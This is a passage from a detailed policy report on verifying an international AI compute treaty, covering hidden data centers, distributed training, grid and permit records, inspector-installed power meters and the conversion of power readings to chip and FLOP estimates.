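| 5 | 105,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

Compute just below the limit would grow tenfold in about five years. The power needed by a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall to 3.9 MW after two years and slightly under 1 MW after five, when its chillers would be the kind found on a hotel.

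The rate is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Omaha site, where compute per building grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year between 2024 and 2026 with no change in IT power. The rate could differ for a state that relies on domestic accelerators, if they improve faster or slower than the world's best.

Better algorithms would shrink the relevant sites further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Combined with the hardware trend, this would cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that first required a 10 MW site would need about 0.4 MW two years later. Both rates come from past trends and may not continue, but even much slower progress would move some dangerous training below the limit.

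Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. Any site they missed would have only its old chips, so its computing power would stay about the same.

### Underground, industrial and underwater sites

A data center underground or inside an industrial building may lack some of the outdoor signs that analysts look for. Other instruments can help, but mainly once analysts suspect a particular site. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from compressors and fans, as well as noise and electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, because someone has to place them near the site. They may provide evidence of an underground facility that no camera could, but placing them in another state would usually require that state's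 permission.

Underwater data centers have been studied in more detail. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 MW. Nothing close to this size exists underwater. A capsule that Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kW and contained no GPUs.

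Heat would be a poor way to find such a cluster in most places. The researchers expect it to warm most open coastal water by less than the natural variation in sea surface temperature, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in steadier waters. In a calm lake or inlet, where heat disperses slowly, they calculate a rise of about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm top layer doesn't mix with the colder water below. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released the water at the surface.

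Sound would carry further. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, although their estimate of its loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from the coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them.

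Detecting the hum would also not identify its source, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce sound at the same frequencies. To confirm that the source was a data center, a checker would probably need an underwater vehicle with sonar, and Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to explicitly permit its use.

An underwater cluster would be easiest to find during construction. It would need pressure-resistant steel containers, which few shipyards can build, and high-power cables. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and the researchers estimate that only 20 to 30 can lay power cables like these. Satellites can monitor the shipyards, and most of the ships broadcast their positions. But this evidence might no longer be available if the owner laid the cable before the agreement began.

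Repairs could also reveal an underwater data center after it is built. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. Not all of these would require hands-on repairs, but Teague and colleagues expect enough maintenance to cause repeated activity at the surface. They conclude that underwater sites are possible but much less likely than undeclared sites on land. Land sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction attracts less attention.

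### Training spread across many sites

A detection limit for single buildings is useful for finding large training runs only if those runs need large buildings. Developers can avoid needing one by dividing the training data among several sites. Each site computes model updates from its share of the data and exchanges them with the other sites over a network. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers this way, though with fast connections between them. Researchers have since developed methods that exchange updates less often and so can use slower connections.

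Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000 each. At about 6 MW, each site would be below the power level at which Clymer's classifier has a record of success. They suggest that a state wanting to break an agreement could accept a 30% increase in cost, though this figure is only an illustration and they did not test how efficient such a run would be. The possibility of splitting a run this way is still a serious objection to relying on searches for large buildings, and it is one reason they recommend tracking chips instead.

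The low monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is partly meant to address this problem. The draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked to perform work together, or if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft, later found that even with this definition, a network of clusters below the threshold could carry out a prohibited run, and an inspector who found one of them might not be able to prove what it was for.

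MIRI then proposed a second threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so this threshold allows far fewer of them in each unregistered cluster. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many clusters. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI also has an interest in showing that its own treaty can work, and it had not yet published the full report when it announced the result.

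A network of small sites is harder to see from above than one large site, but each added site is another that could be exposed. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since the same security service may protect every site. Small sites also have fewer workers who could report them. But MIRI expects a training run under its revised threshold to need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one. With that many sites, even a very small chance of exposure at each could make the whole operation likely to be discovered.

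Distributed training also creates network traffic outside the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten see little value in intercepting the traffic of an ordinary training cluster, because its machines exchange most of their data internally. But separate sites have to send each other updates, so an intelligence agency might find a connection between them. MIRI likewise hopes that inspecting one site could reveal links to the rest, though it accepts that a violator could make those links hard to recognise.

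### Whistleblowers and human intelligence

People who build, supply or work at a data center may know things that satellites can't show, such as which chips it has and who uses them. A single report can also narrow a nationwide search to one address. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedent in verification. The draft treaty would protect researchers who report secret work.

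Human sources may also help find data centers that are too small for satellites to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten rate information gathering, which includes human sources, permits and sales records, as still partly effective at 1,000 and even 100 H100-equivalents if the owner is not hiding the site. They caution that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A state hiding a site would also choose its staff carefully, so success in finding ordinary data centers is weak evidence of how often someone would report a secret one.

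AI may make human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheaper and more widely available but also produce much more disinformation. Officers who have tested a source's reliability over time could then help confirm what the technical evidence seems to show. This is plausible, but the CIA recruits human sources and so has an interest in arguing for their value. Human sources can also give false reports, and an inspector would need physical evidence before accusing another government.

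None of these researchers gives measured data on how often human sources find undeclared data centers. Combining human sources with satellite images should improve the chances, since the two methods can fail for different reasons. How much it helps is uncertain, because a state that hides a site from satellites will probably also try to keep its workers quiet. Governments would have to decide what chance of missing a site they can accept.

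The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the number each side proposed was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The two countries failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

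## Grid records, utility filings and permits

Most data centers appear in records long before they start operating. The owner asks a utility for a connection, applies for permits to build and to run generators, and later pays for the electricity. An analyst can use these documents to find a site or to check a power estimate made from its cooling equipment. But a request for 500 MW shows only how much power the owner wanted, and a permit for 500 MW of generators shows only what the owner may install. Only the electricity bills show how much the site used, and outsiders can rarely see them.

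### What each record measures

| Record | What it measures | Who can usually see it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Power the owner wants | Utility and grid operator; the public may see regional totals |
| Load forecast | Demand expected in a region | Anyone, but usually without site names |
| Air permit | Number and size of generators, and the pollution they may emit | Often anyone |
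| Building registration or tax agreement | Floor area, cost, planned dates | Often anyone |
| Substation plans | Power the grid connection can deliver | Utility; sometimes anyone |
| Meter and billing data | Power and energy used | Utility and its customer |

Connection requests tend to overstate future demand. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 41 GW of new cryptocurrency mines but had approved planning studies for only 9 GW. An approved study doesn't guarantee that the mine will be built.

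Permits have a different weakness, because owners know which figures would bring closer scrutiny. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, found that at least 38 Texas data centers had obtained minor air permits for on-site power since 2024. These permits require no public notice. At more than half of the sites, estimated nitrogen oxide emissions were just under the level that would have required a fuller review. The estimate for one site near San Antonio was 99.8 tons a year, and the threshold was 100. The owners may have designed their sites to stay below the threshold, but a treaty limit would create the same temptation to adjust an estimate.

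Billing data avoids these problems, but utilities and their largest customers often set the terms in private contracts. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reported this about cryptocurrency mines.

### Six figures for one building

Records of a data center's power can differ even when nobody is hiding anything, as they do for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each building an IT power of 103 MW, so confusing the two measures would cause an error of 30 to 40%.

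| Evidence at Abilene | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two substations | 200 MW and 1,000 MW | Grid capacity, equal to 150 MW for each of eight buildings |
| Oracle's statement about six buildings | 618 MW | IT power, equal to 103 MW each |
| Permit for ten gas turbines | 360.5 MW | On-site generation |
| Application for more gas turbines | 1,398 MW | Proposed on-site generation |
| State registration of Building 3 | About 45,000 m² | Floor area, with no power figure |

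The substations, Oracle's statement and the number of chips all fit Epoch AI's estimates. The developer, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At about 2.1 kW each, including a share of the other IT equipment, the GPUs in each building would need 104 MW.

The 200 MW substation fits these figures less well. Epoch AI describes it as enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at peak. The on-site turbines could have supplied the rest, or the buildings may have drawn less than their capacity.

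The generator permits would be a poor basis for an estimate. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, which draws on the permit files, lists 1,398 MW of proposed gas generation and 360.5 MW already operating, which together are about 1.5 times the site's planned capacity of 1.2 GW. The purpose of the turbines is also unclear. The first application described them as "primary and backup power", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*, but Crusoe told Floodlight that they would provide only backup. The permit allows continuous use, which is consistent with both accounts.

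An analyst also has to find the right document. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's summary of the expansion, *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, lists 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year but does not give the megawatts, which appear only in the full application.

Building registrations are better evidence of timing than of power. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives 21 March 2026 as the completion date for Building 3. Epoch AI estimates that the building started operating in late May, citing a March image that showed few cars beside it and Oracle's statement in April that only 200 MW was running. For a Stargate site in nearby Shackelford County, Epoch AI adds six months to the registered completion dates to allow for installing and testing equipment.

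For eight buildings, the range of 139 to 190 MW per building becomes 1,112 to 1,520 MW. The difference of about 400 MW is 40 times the power of the 10,000-chip cluster that Miotti and colleagues would prohibit. Few sites have better public documentation than Abilene, so a limit on total power would need either a margin of more than about 400 MW or access to the meters.

### How an airplane corrected the turbine count

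In April 2025, a coalition of environmental and community groups obtained aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showing 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. This was far more than xAI had sought permission for, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The center represented opponents of the project, but the Federation of American Scientists also reports that 35 turbines were visible.

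It is less clear what xAI was allowed to run at the time. The federation writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, while the law center said that xAI had no air permit. According to Fortune (2025), officials cited an exemption for turbines that ran for up to 364 days, and a lawyer at the center replied that no such exemption existed. The local health department announced a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). An image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines.

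The utility's figures were accurate but did not cover all of the site's power. In May 2025 it reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid, while Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 340 MW before September. A checker who relied on the grid supply alone would have missed over half the load.

A second xAI power plant, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at first had no permits to check. xAI had parked 27 turbines there on trailers, and state regulators classed them as mobile and therefore temporarily exempt. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that a thermal camera on a drone showed 15 of them running in late January 2026, and that public records showed 18 had run at some point since November. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site on 10 March.

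A treaty partner would probably not allow airplanes or drones over such a site. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have shown the number of turbines in Memphis, whose exhaust stacks are visible from above. Finding out how many were running would still have required thermal images or fuel records.

### A steady load and what else produces one

If someone does obtain billing data, the pattern of demand can help them identify computing. An office building uses much more power by day than by night, while a data center draws a nearly constant amount. The load factor expresses the difference:

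load factor = average power / peak power

A data center with a peak of 10 MW and an average of 9.5 MW has a load factor of 0.95. An office complex with the same peak and an average of 4 MW has a load factor of 0.4. Over a year, the data center would use about 83,000 megawatt-hours and the offices about 35,000.

Many other customers also have steady loads. At 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals, university campuses and ordinary data centers. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses Chinese facilities. At 1 MW, similar loads include supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and at 100 kW the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that power monitoring works for 100,000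 H100-equivalents, partly works for 10,000 or 1,000, and fails for 100. If the owner is hiding the site, they expect monitoring to work only partly even at the largest size.

A utility also knows each customer's name and address, which would quickly explain most steady loads. An evader could get around this by using a connection with a plausible history. In Rockdale, Texas, one large industrial load replaced another when two cryptocurrency mines moved onto the site of a former aluminum smelter. EIA reports that each mine may need up to 500 MW.

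Billing data would still help when combined with satellite images. In the earlier example, a search of 100,000 buildings produced about 1,000 false candidates. If only 5% of those also had a large, steady load, the list would shrink to about 50, few enough to investigate one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same general point, that a data center may look like an ordinary building but still have an unusual electricity bill.

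No one appears to have tested such a search on a whole country. EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, but it used trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and mining firms' replies to letters from members of Congress, rather than the mines' loads. It found the maximum power for 101 of the mines, a total of 10,275 MW, and had both location and capacity for only 52.

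EIA's estimates of actual electricity use were rough. It calculated from global Bitcoin data that US mining consumed between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours in 2023. It also estimated about 70 terawatt-hours from the sites it had found, assuming they ran at 80% of capacity. The two estimates agree only because the first range is so wide. More important for a treaty, EIA could not confidently locate many of the sites, even though it was searching its own country and companies had little reason to hide.

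### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

Legal reporting duties can produce better data than a search. Under the European Union's 2024 rules, owners of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report their installed power and annual energy use, among other figures, to a European database. That threshold is enough power for only a few hundred H100s, so the rules cover sites that satellites would miss. But the public sees mainly national and EU totals, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. A treaty inspector would need the individual reports and a way to check the exempt sites.

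US federal law allows EIA to require energy data from major consumers. In January 2024 the agency obtained emergency approval for a survey requiring cryptocurrency miners to report monthly from February to July. It abandoned the survey after a mining company and a trade group sued. More than two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of the size of mining operations as an option for the federal government. Legal authority to collect data is therefore of limited use if companies can block collection in court.

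A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 MW or more to tell their utility if they have made a similar request for power elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. This should reduce double counting in forecasts, but the information goes to the utility, and the threshold is more than seven times the 10 MW that a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' cap would need.

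### Who can see Chinese power data

State-owned companies run China's electricity grid. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid cover most of the country, and a provincial company serves western Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its Horinger data center. The Chinese government could therefore list large, steady loads more easily than the US government, which would have to collect data from many utilities. Outsiders have no comparable access to electricity bills.

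China's public electricity figures are too coarse to reveal a single data center. The National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity use for the whole country and broad sectors. A data center drawing 100 MW all year would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours, less than 0.01% of a national total of roughly 10,000. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison concerns the whole economy, so it gives little reason to expect that anyone could find one data center the same way.

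Planning documents give more detail. China requires an energy-saving review for new projects expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, a constant load of about 0.6 MW. Some local authorities have published decisions that name a data center and its expected annual energy use. An analyst abroad may find these online, but they describe plans, and officials can choose not to publish a decision about a sensitive site. Epoch AI cautions that access to permits varies between local governments in the United States and even more between countries.

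An agreement could make up for the shortage of public information about Chinese sites by requiring both governments to hand over grid records. The Chinese government controls the companies that keep China's records, so the American side would have to consider whether those records are reliable. It could check them against satellite images or readings from meters installed under the agreement.

### Power that never crosses the grid

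A data center with its own power plant may not appear in grid records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly easy way to evade power monitoring at any scale, and think it may come to look normal. It is already common in the United States. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 gas power plants planned for data centers. One in central Texas would generate up to 2,409 MW only for the data center beside it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Company plans massive gas power plant for data center* (2026).

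A site that generates its own power still needs fuel. A gas plant that generates 10 MW at 38% efficiency burns roughly 60,000 cubic metres of gas a day. Two or three tanker trucks of liquefied gas could deliver that much, but a 100 MW site would need more than twenty trucks a day and would probably use a pipeline. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported that the turbines at Colossus ran on gas from a main that xAI had built. Burning fuel on site also adds heat, which could make the site easier to spot with a thermal camera. At 38% efficiency, a plant would release about 16 MW of heat through its exhaust and other losses for every 10 MW of electricity.

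Pipeline and permit records may name a company other than the data center's owner. Near Abilene, VoltaGrid applied to run gas engines for a neighboring data center, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, so a search for the data center's owner could miss the engines. Equipment orders can also be hard to link to a site. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe ordered 29 turbines with nearly 1 GW of capacity from GE Vernova, without specifying where it would install them. Cleanview suggests that most or all could be for Abilene, mainly because the numbers match the site's planned capacity.

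Power plant statistics may also expose a computing load. EIA collects output data from nearly every US plant, and it tracked five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had moved in. From 2021, their generation and the share of it used on site both rose sharply. An analyst could look for the same pattern elsewhere, but it would be visible only if the cluster were large compared with the plant. A large coal plant typically uses 5% or more of its output to run its own pumps, fans and coal mills. For a 1,000 MW plant, that is at least 50 MW, and a 10 MW cluster could pass as part of it. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring.

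## Installed power meters, and what a power reading says about chips and FLOP

Under an agreement, inspectors could install their own power meters in declared data centers instead of relying on the other state's utility bills. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such meters to help check whether an operator has declared all the computing at a site. Secure chips would repeat part of the declared work to check the declaration itself.

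Inspectors could add meters to existing data centers, whereas on-chip activity logs may require new chips. But Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and that until then operators could probably get around the checks.

### Where inspectors would put the meters

| Position | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Power entering the whole site from the grid | Includes cooling; misses on-site generation |
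| Data hall | IT power of one hall | Misses equipment elsewhere on the site |
| Rack | Power of one cabinet of servers | Needs many meters and close access |

A reading of 150 MW at the substation could mean 125 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, or 107 MW at a PUE of 1.4. Meters in the data halls remove this uncertainty. Together with a substation meter, they also help inspectors look for undeclared equipment on the same site. If the substation supplied 150 MW and the halls used 110 MW, cooling and other equipment would have to account for the remaining 40 MW. If inspectors could explain only 30 MW of that, the other 10 MW would be enough to run about 10,000 H100s.

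Rack meters could show which groups of chips were busy. But if each rack drew 130 kW, a site with 150 MW of IT power would have more than 1,100 racks, each needing a meter, a seal and a data connection.

### Accuracy, tampering and second feeds

Ordinary measurement error would be small. Power companies commonly bill large customers with meters of accuracy class 0.2 or 0.5, which means a maximum error of 0.2% or 0.5% under specified conditions. The transformers that scale down the current and voltage for the meter add further errors. If the meter and both transformers were each off by 0.2% in the same direction, a reading of 150 MW would be wrong by 0.9 MW, the power of about 900 H100s. Such a reading would still be far more accurate than any estimate from satellite images.

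Tampering is a bigger concern. Seals on the meter, its transformers and the wiring between them can show that someone has opened the equipment, and nuclear inspectors already use seals this way. The meter can also add the time, a serial number and a digital signature to each reading, so that inspectors can tell if a reading is missing, altered or repeated. The signature proves which meter produced the reading, but not that the meter was still connected to the right cable, so inspectors would have to check the wiring too.

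Both sides also have to trust the meter. The host state would want to take it apart to look for hidden transmitters, but the inspectors could not be sure afterwards that the host had left it unchanged. The inspectors could instead bring several identical meters, let the host choose some at random to dismantle, and install the others.

Even a perfect meter misses power that arrives through another cable. Inspectors could compare the site's wiring plans with its actual cables and put meters on its generators and batteries. The heat that the cooling system removes provides a separate check. For a water-cooled hall:

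heat removed = water flow × 4.2 kJ per kg per °C × temperature rise

If 1,000 kilograms of water flow through the hall each second and leave 10°C warmer, they carry away 42 MW of heat. If the hall's power meters showed only 30 MW, it would have a second source of power. Flow and temperature sensors also have errors, so this check is better at finding a large hidden supply than a small one.

### What finer time resolution adds

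Billing meters usually record energy over intervals of 15 minutes to an hour. These readings show how much energy a site used and whether its load was steady, but not whether its chips were training a model or answering queries. In each training iteration, thousands of accelerators compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, and this cycle often repeats about once a second. A meter has to take more than two samples per cycle to record this variation, and averaging over a whole cycle removes it.

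Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole facility could pick up this rhythm. They simulated five-minute power traces of data centers running either one large training run or inference (using a finished model to answer queries), with smaller training jobs in the background. Their detector divides each trace into 16-second frames and looks for a frequency that stands out in frame after frame and changes only slowly. The frequency can change because slow chips and network problems alter the length of an iteration.

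The detector found at least 96% of the training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the inference traces. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. At that 1% rate per trace, monitoring a site all day would still produce about three false alarms. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

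They also tried eight ways of disguising training. Only extreme variation in the work done in each iteration hid many runs. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of the five-minute traces, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a separate experiment with a small language model, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. It is unclear whether a frontier model would also need that much more compute.

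These results are promising, but nobody has yet reproduced them with a meter at a real data center. The simulated training follows published measurements, while the simulated inference rests on the researchers' assumptions and has not been checked against real traces. Some inference jobs process queries in regular batches and could look like training. Batteries or other equipment that smooths the load for the grid could also remove the signal. Inspectors could respond by placing the meter between that equipment and the chips.

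Detecting a training rhythm in power readings doesn't show how large the run is, which matters because the proposed treaty limits allow some training. At a site permitted to train below 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, an inspector would need other evidence to tell a lawful run from one that exceeded the limit.

### Measurements on individual chips

So far, measurements on real hardware come from single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of training, inference and other computing, from 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier put 97% of the traces in the right category, even for AI models not in its training data.

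The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the part of each training step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. Inference has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but reducing the rate 256-fold, to about 39,000, made little difference. That is still far more than the two samples a second needed to track the regular changes in a whole cluster's power draw.

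They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule that detects the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached similar accuracy on undisguised work using the chip's own power and activity readings. However, an operator who controls the software could falsify these readings.

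A classifier trained on known disguises may miss new ones, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

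One false alarm is not enough to estimate the rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would have to combine signals from many chips or investigate only alarms that persisted. Kimpson used a small model with 168 million parameters, so the test also doesn't show how the method performs when thousands of chips train together.

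The detector can also fail if the recordings of permitted work are flawed. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for almost all of the idle time the detector later monitored, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. Training mixed into the recordings was more dangerous, because the detector could then miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the mistake. Inspectors would have to control what the chip was doing while they recorded it, and could later run known training to test the detector. That test wouldn't catch every failure, because the detector may pick up ordinary training but miss disguised training.

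Finer readings also expose more of the operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of AI models, so a state would have good reason not to share these readings with another government. A sealed device could analyse the readings on site and report only whether the work matched the declaration, but both sides would then have to trust the analysis as well as the meter.

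### From megawatts to chips and FLOP

Epoch AI uses the following formula to estimate how many chips a site has:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power the manufacturer designed one accelerator to draw. Server overhead accounts for processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead accounts for the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch AI uses an IT overhead of 1.14 for all chips. For Nvidia chips, it calculates server overhead from data sheets, and for other chips it uses a combined server and IT overhead of 1.74. With that combined overhead, a chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1.74 kW of IT power, so 10 MW would supply about 5,700 chips.

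Multiplying the number of chips by peak FLOP/s, utilization and running time then gives the operations those chips could perform. With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, the 5,700 chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. This is an estimate of what a typical large run might achieve, and a more efficient operator could exceed it. The calculation gives an upper limit only if it assumes 100% utilization.

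The meter measures only power and time, and every other term can introduce an error:

- Chip power is a design maximum, while the meter records actual use. If the chips ran at 80% of their maximum, the formula would undercount them by a fifth. It would miss chips that were switched off altogether.
- The combined overhead of 1.74 comes from one Nvidia server design. If the true figure for another manufacturer's servers were 1.5, the site would have 16% more chips than estimated. If it were 2.0, it would have 13% fewer.
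- Data sheets often give peak rates for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. This doubles the apparent speed, and Epoch AI halves the figure because most training doesn't benefit from it.
- Utilization depends on the software and the network. Chips waiting for data still draw power, so a high power reading doesn't prove that they are doing much arithmetic.

### The same megawatt at Horinger and Omaha

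Chip type has a large effect on the result, as two entries in Epoch AI's directory show. *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The other entry covers Google's site in Omaha, which uses several generations of Google's own accelerators, called TPUs.

| | Horinger | Omaha |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 237 MW |
| Compute, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 199,000 |
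| Peak 8-bit operations a second | 1.60 × 10²⁰ | 3.93 × 10²⁰ |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 840 |
| Projected IT power | 351 MW | 395 MW |
| Projected H100-equivalents | 141,000 | 904,000 |
| Projected H100-equivalents per MW | 402 | 2,289 |
| Date of projection | First quarter of 2028 | Third quarter of 2028 |

Omaha has about 1.8 times as much compute per megawatt today. This ratio mainly reflects chip specifications and Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips each company installed, since nobody outside the companies has counted the chips. But it shows how inaccurate an inspector's compute estimate could be if they misidentified the hardware, even with an accurate power reading.

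The power figures are estimates too. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI's November 2026 report on Horinger estimated a capacity of 286 MW for four buildings, three of them operational. Epoch AI based this estimate on the size and number of the buildings' cooling units, and compared it with a substation capacity of 304 MW and backup generators totalling 230 MW. The directory entry then assumes that only about 76% of the rack space is in use, based on a reported figure for the wider Horinger area. This lowers the estimate to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens. A meter in each hall would replace both the cooling estimate and the occupancy assumption.

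In Epoch AI's estimates, sites with the same chips can differ in H100-equivalents per megawatt. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW for another site in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI believes uses Ascend 910Cs. That is 557 per megawatt, 17% more than at Horinger, and Horinger has too few of the older 910Bs to explain the whole difference.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. If Colossus 2 still had the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated for June, Horinger had about 18% as much IT power. A cap in megawatts would therefore treat the two sites as much closer in size than they are in compute.

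Epoch AI projects that Omaha's advantage over Horinger in H100-equivalents per megawatt will grow to about 5.7 times in 2028. However, the Omaha figure is for two quarters later than the Horinger figure and includes an extra building. For the first quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 503,000 H100-equivalents and 316 MW at Omaha, which is about four times as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as at Horinger. As of May 2026, Google had not started work on either of the two additional buildings, so these figures depend heavily on assumptions about future chips.

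The projected fall in Horinger's density is partly due to how Epoch AI counts compute. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that the Ascend 950PR was then the only Chinese AI chip that supported 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, the format Epoch AI believes most frontier training uses. Horinger's present 8-bit figure must therefore refer to integer arithmetic, which is less useful for training. Epoch AI expects the next building to use Ascend 950DTs, which perform 10¹⁵ 8-bit floating-point operations a second according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Each 950DT counts as only about half an H100-equivalent, but the new chips could still be better for training than that score suggests.

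Manufacturing is a more lasting reason for the gap. Epoch AI describes Huawei as confined to older processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class. The company's main alternative is to stack logic circuits vertically, which Epoch AI does not expect to reach an Ascend chip until 2030.

### A 90-day ceiling for 150 MW

Suppose meters showed that a site used 150 MW of IT power continuously for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. The table gives how much computation the site could have done at the present density of each listed site, assuming 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the 8-bit rate, as on an H100.

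| Chips like those at | H100-equivalents | 8-bit, 100% utilization | 8-bit, 40% utilization | 16-bit, 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 71,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
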